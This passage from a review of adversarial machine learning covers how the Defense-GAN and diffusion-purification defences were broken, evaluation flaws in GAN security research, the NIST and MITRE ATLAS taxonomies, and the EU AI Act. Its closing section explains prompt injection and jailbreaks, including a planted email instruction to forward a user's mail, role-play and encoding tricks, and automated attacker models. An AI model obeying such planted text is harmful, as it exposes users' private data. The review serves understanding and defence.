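The comparison puts adversarial training at a disadvantage because Defense-GAN used the one-step version, which was already known to resist stronger attacks poorly. Defense-GAN's own results are impressive but odd. An attacker who knows everything about the system should do at least as well as one who doesn't, yet the defence did better against the white-box attack than the black-box one. The gap was much wider on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, where accuracy was 37–59% under the black-box attack and 63–90% under the white-box attack.

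Samangouei and colleagues believed that the search protected the system. A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the original image, and has to backpropagate through all 200 steps of the search to get it. They argued that this computation becomes impractical as $L$ grows.

### How the defence failed

A classifier isn't robust just because its gradient is hard to compute. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference, including Defense-GAN. Seven of them obstructed the attacker's gradient without removing the adversarial examples. In Defense-GAN, the long chain of search steps can make the gradient vanish or explode.

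They avoided the chain by searching over the generator's inputs. For an image $x$, they looked for a $z$ that minimises

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer and $c$ sets how much that matters. The result is an adversarial example that the generator itself can produce, so a perfect search would find it and pass it on unchanged.

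A simplified case shows why such images can exist. Suppose an image has two pixels and the generator can produce only images whose second pixel is 0. An attacker adds 0.1 to the first pixel and 0.3 to the second. Replacing the altered image with the nearest one the generator can produce removes the 0.3 but keeps the 0.1. If the 0.1 alone is enough to change the classifier's answer, the defence fails.

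Assuming a perfect search, this attack worked on every image, and the changes were on average less than one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. It failed against the real Defense-GAN because the imperfect search moved the images away from the points the attackers had chosen, so some of the protection came from errors in the search.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the imperfect search. Their method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, runs the real defence to produce the classifier's input, but computes the gradient as if the cleaning step returned its input unchanged. This is roughly true because the cleaned image resembles the original, and the errors matter little over many steps. The attack lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%. Of the seven defences with obstructed gradients, Defense-GAN was the only one they did not defeat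 completely. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans images with a different kind of generative model, fell from a claimed 46% on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

A later revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) claims to break Defense-GAN more thoroughly than earlier work, using an attack that searches for pairs of images the generator can produce. Combining the same attack with adversarial training raised robust accuracy on MNIST from 91.88% to 96.26% against perturbations of bounded L2 norm. The generator was more useful for finding hard training examples than for cleaning inputs.

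### Testing against an informed attacker

Samangouei and colleagues tested white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the system, but their simulated attacker followed a standard recipe that the defence happened to disrupt. A real attacker would notice this and try something else. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, designed specifically to defeat the defence once it is complete. If the defender then changes the system, the test has to start again.

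They also list warning signs that a test is too weak:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some images.
- Random changes find adversarial examples that the gradient missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

Defense-GAN's published results already showed at least two of these signs. One was the odd black-box results, and another was that the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on more than 90% of the digits even with no limit on its changes.

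A fair test of a defence keeps the most successful attack for each image. If one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both leaves 0%. Slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a classifier more robust, according to Athalye and colleagues.

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot prove that it works, because the next attack may be better. But some defences do survive hard testing. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims that Mądry and colleagues made for adversarial training, one of the nine defences they examined.

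### Purification with diffusion models

After Defense-GAN, researchers continued to clean inputs but replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. The best-known system, DiffPure, adds random noise to an image and then uses the model to remove it. The noise should drown out the small adversarial change, and the model should restore a natural picture.

The dispute over testing also returned. An attacker again has to compute a gradient through many steps, which takes a lot of memory, and must average over many runs because the noise makes each one different. DiffPure's developers had tried an adaptive attack that estimates the full gradient with a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether that was the best method, since its accuracy depends on the solver.

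*DiffAttack* (2023) then reported a much stronger attack, which cut the accuracy of diffusion-based purification on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 46.88% while changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels. Purification had been ahead of the best defences that didn't use diffusion, which scored about 65%, but the new result put it well behind them.

*ADBM* (2024) found that one of the improved tests still didn't compute the full gradient and that another used too few steps or too few random runs. Diffusion purification resisted attacks better than PixelDefend, but its first published robustness figure was also far too high.

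### What 289 publications add up to

Most GAN defences in cybersecurity lack the standard attacks and public leaderboard available for testing image classifiers, and Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues found limited evidence for them. Of the 289 publications they reviewed, 131 (45.3%) were offline proofs of concept on a single dataset. Another 35 came closer to real use, for example by using a testbed or measuring the resources needed to run on actual devices. None showed a system working over a sustained period in a live operation.

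Of the 231 publications with original experiments, 89.6% compared their system with something else, but only 13.4% included an explicit ablation, a test that removes one component and keeps the rest. Without one, readers can't tell whether an improvement came from the GAN or from a better classifier around it. GAN training can turn out differently each time, but only 16 publications reported repeated runs. Seventeen released code, data or other materials. The most widely used dataset was NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of a collection from 1999.

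Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues found 150 candidate comparisons that used the same dataset and measure, but six compared a result with itself, and none used both the same training and test splits and the same data preparation. They therefore decided not to calculate an average effect, as a review normally would, or even count how many results favoured GANs.

Accuracy figures from different detection papers can't be meaningfully compared or averaged when the papers split their data differently. One attack can generate thousands of nearly identical connections, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data, so a detector can score well by remembering them. If another researcher keeps each attack entirely on one side of the split, a better detector may get a lower score. Claims of 99% and 97% accuracy from two such papers therefore don't show which detector is better.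 Of the 200 detection papers, 179 also named no specific threat, such as an attacker who adapts or an attack missing from the training data, so it is unclear what their detectors protect against.

The reviewers could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports they wanted to read in full, so their percentages may not hold for the whole literature. Companies may run GAN-based defences without publishing the results, so the lack of published field evidence doesn't mean nobody uses them.

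### Why 99% accuracy can be useless

Accuracy appeared in 87.4% of the experiments, but only 27.7% gave the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. This omission matters because real attacks are rare. Suppose a detector flags 99% of attacks and passes 99% of normal connections, so that its accuracy is 99% whatever the mix. The table compares a balanced test set with a day on a busy network:

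| | Test set | One day of live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacks | 5,000 | 100 |
| Attacks flagged | 4,950 | 99 |
| Normal connections flagged | 50 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real attacks | 99% | 1% |

If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 840 hours, which would occupy more than 100 people for an eight-hour shift. The staff would start ignoring alarms and miss attacks that the detector had caught.

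For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only 99 normal connections a day, a false positive rate of about 0.01%. It would then make 100 mistakes in a million connections, counting the one attack it misses, for an accuracy of 99.99%. A detector that never raises an alarm would also make 100 mistakes, so accuracy can't distinguish the two.

The same problem affects AnoGAN. Schlegl and colleagues reported that 88% of the patches it flagged were diseased, but their figures imply that about half of all the test patches were diseased. If only 1% were, about 6% of the flagged patches would be diseased.

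Adding synthetic attacks to a detector's training data can make false alarms more common. Suppose a defender generates enough to make up half the training data, and a pattern is 99 times as common in attacks as in normal traffic. The detector learns to give a connection with this pattern a 99% probability of being an attack. In live traffic with one attack per 10,000 connections, the true probability is about 1%. A defender who knows roughly how common attacks are can correct the probabilities or raise the threshold for an alarm, but a higher threshold also lets more attacks through.

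## Official lists of attacks and what attackers do in practice

Most papers on GAN-based detection don't name a specific threat, but researchers who want to do so can take one from an official list. The most detailed is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025), which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's web page for the document dates it to March 2025 and lists no later edition. In June 2025, NIST added a note about an error on the first page of the index of attacks.

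### The NIST taxonomy

NIST treats predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI, such as chatbots. For both, it sorts attacks mainly by the three goals that Biggio and Roli used. For generative systems it adds another category, misuse, in which someone gets around the restrictions the system's owner has placed on its output. Supply-chain attacks, which tamper with a model or one of its components before the user receives it, have their own heading.

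| Category | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data, model and clean-label poisoning; energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning; prompt injection |
| Integrity | Evasion; targeted, backdoor, clean-label and model poisoning | Data, targeted and backdoor poisoning; prompt injection; misaligned outputs |
| Privacy | Membership inference; reconstruction; property inference; model extraction | Membership inference; extraction of training data or hidden instructions; backdoor poisoning; prompt injection; leaks from users' conversations and connected resources |
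| Misuse | – | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies training examples but can't choose their labels. This can happen with malware, because anyone can submit files to a shared database, where antivirus programs label them. A property inference attack reveals a fact about the whole training set, such as the proportion of patients with a certain disease.

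Biggio and Roli's 2017 grid had two empty cells, and the research that NIST describes fills both. The first was for attackers who make a system unavailable without altering its training data. An energy-latency attack does this with inputs that take unusually long to process. If a spam filter needs a millisecond for an ordinary email but half a second for a specially written one, a spammer can keep it fully occupied by sending two of the special emails every second.

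The second empty cell was for privacy attacks that use the training data. NIST cites work showing that an attacker who first poisons the training data can infer its properties more effectively.

The supply-chain heading fits less well because it describes how an attack arrives rather than what the attacker wants. A backdoored generator like those Rawat and others described in 2021 would violate integrity and also reach its victims through the supply chain.

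NIST classifies each attack along five axes. MalGAN, the generator that Hu and Tan trained to disguise malware, would come out as follows:

- **Type of system:** predictive, because the target is a classifier.
- **Stage of learning:** deployment, because the malware detector has already finished training.
- **Goal:** an integrity violation, because the detector passes malware as harmless.
- **Capabilities:** control of the test data, and query access to the detector.
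- **Knowledge:** gray-box, because the attacker knows which features the detector uses.

Hu and Tan called MalGAN a black-box attack, although it assumes the attacker knows which features the detector uses. NIST reserves "black-box" for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system and lists knowledge of the features as a typical gray-box assumption. Someone comparing MalGAN with a true black-box attack would therefore overestimate how well it works for an attacker who knows nothing about the system.

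The January 2024 edition used the same five axes. It called the extra category for generative systems "abuse" and discussed it under indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text for a model to read. The 2025 edition defines misuse more broadly, to include users who try to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot. It also adds the index with its reference numbers, and sections on real-world attacks, AI agents and benchmarks. It drops a section on deserialization, a software flaw that lets a model file run malicious code when someone opens it. This fits NIST's decision to leave attacks on the surrounding software to ordinary cybersecurity.

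Neither edition specifies how much risk organisations should accept, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that estimating the likelihood of attacks was beyond the document's scope. An attack's inclusion in the taxonomy therefore doesn't show that anyone has used it outside a laboratory.

### GANs in the taxonomy

GANs appear in three places in the text of the 2025 edition. The section on property inference lists them among the models that researchers have attacked this way. The introduction to generative AI names them alongside diffusion models and GPT, the type of model behind many chatbots. The glossary defines a GAN as two networks that compete in a zero-sum game, and cites a 2016 textbook that Goodfellow co-wrote rather than the 2014 paper. This definition fits the original minimax loss better than the loss most practitioners use.

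NIST's history of evasion doesn't include GANs either. It begins with a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, continues with the spam-filter attacks of 2004 and reaches deep networks in 2013. The choice of 1988 is debatable, since Kearns and Li studied malicious errors in training examples, which is closer to poisoning than to evasion.

The number of mentions is small partly because NIST classifies an attack by its effect and by what the attacker needs. An evasion attack therefore belongs to the same category whether the attacker used a GAN or changed the file by hand. Using a GAN to reconstruct faces from a recognition model would likewise come under reconstruction.

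NIST names dozens of individual methods, including projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but its discussion of evasion includes no GAN-based attack. It also describes a defence that uses a generative model to work out a backdoor's likely trigger, but doesn't specify what kind of model. GANs seem to be one of many tools for security specialists, and seldom the most important.

### MITRE ATLAS

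ATLAS is a public database of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, it contains tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as gaining access to a model, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE modelled the database on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

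Suppose a spammer finds out which filter a company uses, opens an email account protected by it, trains a substitute model on the filter's decisions and then words an email to get past the filter. NIST's taxonomy mainly classifies the last step, as evasion, while ATLAS can describe the whole sequence. This helps a security team because it may be easier to stop the spammer at an earlier step, for instance by limiting how many test emails one account can receive.

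ATLAS also changes much faster. In September 2025, version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). By November, according to Vectra AI, version 5.1.0 had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies. MITRE released version 5.4.0 in February 2026. Cunningham (2026) describes a further expansion through a project called Secure AI, with new techniques, mitigations and case studies.

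The number of case studies grew by 27% in about two months. The count depends on how many cases people submit and how quickly MITRE adds them, and it includes demonstrations by researchers, so the increase doesn't mean that attacks became 27% more common.

In version 5.0.0, MITRE introduced Technique Maturity, which grades the evidence for each technique on the list. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it. Cunningham's update adds a filter for these grades, so a security team can view only the techniques that attackers are known to have used.

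### The EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act turns part of this vocabulary into a legal duty. High-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against four kinds of attack:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training;
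- adversarial examples, which the Act also calls model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks.

The article's list ends with "model flaws", which are weaknesses rather than attacks. The article mentions neither GANs nor prompt injection. It would probably still cover an email that tricks an AI assistant into revealing other emails, because the email comes from a third party and alters the system's output. It is less clear whether the article covers authorised users who get a chatbot to bypass its own restrictions.

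The duty was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment that year delayed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

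The duty won't cover many of the systems that people have attacked. The Act doesn't generally treat spam filters as high-risk, and its category for biometric systems excludes those that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

### The dispute over threat models

Critics have long argued that research on attacks studies opponents who hardly exist. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), one of the best-known criticisms, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues questioned the usual rule that an attacker may change each pixel only slightly. The rule describes an attacker who must start from a particular image and make sure nobody notices the change.

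Few real attackers have to make their changes too small to notice. Spammers can write any email that sells their product, and someone who wants to hide from a camera can put on a mask. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or knock it down, and human drivers would miss it too. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real case in which an attack had to be indistinguishable from the original. They wanted researchers who claim to improve security to say which attacker they have in mind, but they didn't object to studying small changes as a way to understand classifiers.

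This criticism applies to most robustness figures for image classifiers. A classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of 8 brightness levels may do much worse when the attacker can crop the picture or put a sticker on it. Such attacks can be cruder than projected gradient descent and still fall outside the set of changes $\Delta$ that the classifier trained against.

Interviews suggest that companies worried about attacks but were poorly prepared for them. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The organisations worried most about data poisoning. The interviews took place before most companies used language models. Worry is also weak evidence of danger, because people may fear poisoning after reading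 about it.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked larger groups this question. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), they surveyed 139 practitioners, some of whom had experienced real attacks on their systems. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), they asked 271 practitioners how they used AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the attacks that researchers study most. They found that every kind of attack could apply to some real system, but that researchers often assumed the attacker had access to information, such as the model or its training data, that outsiders rarely have.

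This supports a milder version of the criticism, that the categories of attack are realistic but many experiments make the attacker too strong. White-box tests do so on purpose, to estimate the worst case, and are misleading only when someone treats the result as a forecast.

Apruzzese and colleagues state their position in the title of their 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. One of their case studies, which NIST summarises, concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. The detector combines several models and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had used simple tricks, such as cropping, masking or blurring parts of the page, and none of the 100 pages showed signs of an optimisation method.

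The finding is useful because it is based on attacks by real criminals, but the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A better attack would get the page classified as harmless with high confidence, and no analyst would see it. The case study shows that simple tricks are common and can at least make a commercial detector's classifications uncertain. It doesn't rule out that a few phishers use gradients and succeed.

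Attackers also have good reason to avoid gradients when simpler methods take less time. If blurring a logo takes a minute and works, a criminal gains nothing by spending a week training a substitute model. A defence that stops the simple tricks could make the extra work worthwhile, so sophisticated attacks may appear later even if they are absent today.

### Documented attacks

The 2025 edition of the taxonomy describes several attacks on working systems, some of them taken from ATLAS. The table adds who carried them out, as far as NIST reports it:

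| Target | What happened | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| ID.me, a face-verification service | More than 80,000 attempts in late 2020 to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures | People trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently |
| ID.me again, reported in 2022 | A man in wigs verified fake driver's licences as part of a $2.5 million fraud | One suspect, according to prosecutors |
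| Gmail's spam filter, around 2016 | Millions of emails sent to mislead the filter as it learned | Spammers |
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, 2016 | Users corrupted its behaviour in under 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline | Twitter users |
| VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service | Many slightly different copies of one ransomware family led to its misclassification | Not stated |
| Cylance's malware detector | An evasion method that worked generally, not only on one file | Researchers |
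| Proofpoint's email protection | Attack prepared on a substitute model | Researchers |

The substitute model comes from a demonstration by researchers. The criminals mostly used things anyone can get, such as wigs or large numbers of emails. This agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues, although seven cases are far too few for a firm conclusion.

All three poisoning cases involved systems that kept learning from what the public sent them. NIST points out that poisoning is otherwise difficult, because the attacker needs some control over training. Outsiders have little opportunity to poison a model that a company trains once on its own records, but much more if the company scrapes training data from the web. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed address and replace the pictures there. NIST cites research that found this practical on a small budget.

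Deepfakes are the only clear use of generative models in the table, and GANs may have produced some of them. The figure of 80,000 includes attempts of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many people used a deepfake or how many succeeded.

The list is very short compared with the research. Between 2021 and July 2024, researchers posted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning to a leading preprint server. But public records will always miss some attacks. Phishers don't announce when a page gets past detection, and a company that discovers a poisoned model has little reason to publicise it. A successful membership inference attack may leave no trace, because the attacker only sends ordinary-looking queries.

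Records from 2025 and 2026 show attention shifting to AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. MITRE added techniques against agents to ATLAS in September 2025, along with a new case study submitted by a user. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 update of ATT&CK includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and new techniques that either target AI or rely on it.

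The Mexican breach shows that attackers use AI in serious crimes, but it is not evidence that they attack machine learning systems, because AI helped the intruders and was not the system they had to fool.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. If an assistant is asked to summarise a user's emails, and one email contains a sentence telling it to forward the others to a stranger, the model may treat that sentence as another instruction and carry it out. This attack is called prompt injection. NIST compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which somebody types database commands into a form meant for data.

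In a direct attack, the attacker is the person using the system. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants text in an email, web page or document for somebody else's model to read, and the user is often the victim. A jailbreak is a direct attack meant to get around a model's restrictions on harmful answers.

Prompt injection was already in the 2024 edition, and the current index lists it under every goal an attacker of a generative system might have. Planted text can keep a model busy with a pointless task (availability), make it give a false summary (integrity) or have it send private data to an outsider (privacy). Companies have also connected language models to their documents, email and other software, so a misled model can now do more than give a wrong answer. The attack also takes little effort, since an indirect injection may only require editing a web page, while a poisoner has to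 tamper with the training data.

Prompt injection has much in common with evasion. In both, the attacker changes only the model's input and leaves the trained model alone. Some attackers also use gradients to choose which words or characters to try, searching for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to a request it should refuse. Strings that work on a model whose parameters are public often work on other models too, much as adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers.

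Other attackers don't need gradients. They can ask the model to play a role, or write the request in a code that the model can interpret but that its safety training didn't cover. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning can try this, so prompt injection fits the pattern that Apruzzese and colleagues found among phishers.

A third approach resembles the GAN-based attacks on classifiers. An attacking language model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge scores how harmful the answers are. The attacking model can train with this score as its reward. AdvGAN's generator learned from the target's gradient, but here the attacking model only needs to query the target. This setup isn't a GAN, because neither model is trained to imitate a dataset and the target usually stays fixed.

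Evasion with an adversarial image exploits a difference between what a model detects and what people see. An injected instruction doesn't depend on this difference, although attackers often hide the instruction from the user. A person reading the email would understand the instruction and know that a stranger has no right to give orders. The model fails to distinguish the user's instructions from a stranger's, so making it less sensitive to small changes in its input doesn't solve the problem.

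To defend language models, developers have trained them to give some instructions priority over others, marked untrusted text so that the models can recognise it, and used a second model to detect attacks. Another method, borrowed from defences for image classifiers, averages the answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt. NIST concludes that none of the current methods gives full protection. Attackers can also fool the detectors, which are often language models themselves.

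NIST also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesirable way, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. An attacker still has to find the prompt, so training that makes the behaviour rarer can be worthwhile. But a developer can't prove a model safe by showing that it refused everything in a test.

NIST therefore suggests that designers assume some injections will succeed and design systems to limit the damage. For the email assistant, the designer could let one model read incoming messages but leave all sending to a second model that never reads text from strangers. A planted instruction could still produce a misleading summary, but the model that read it could not forward anything.
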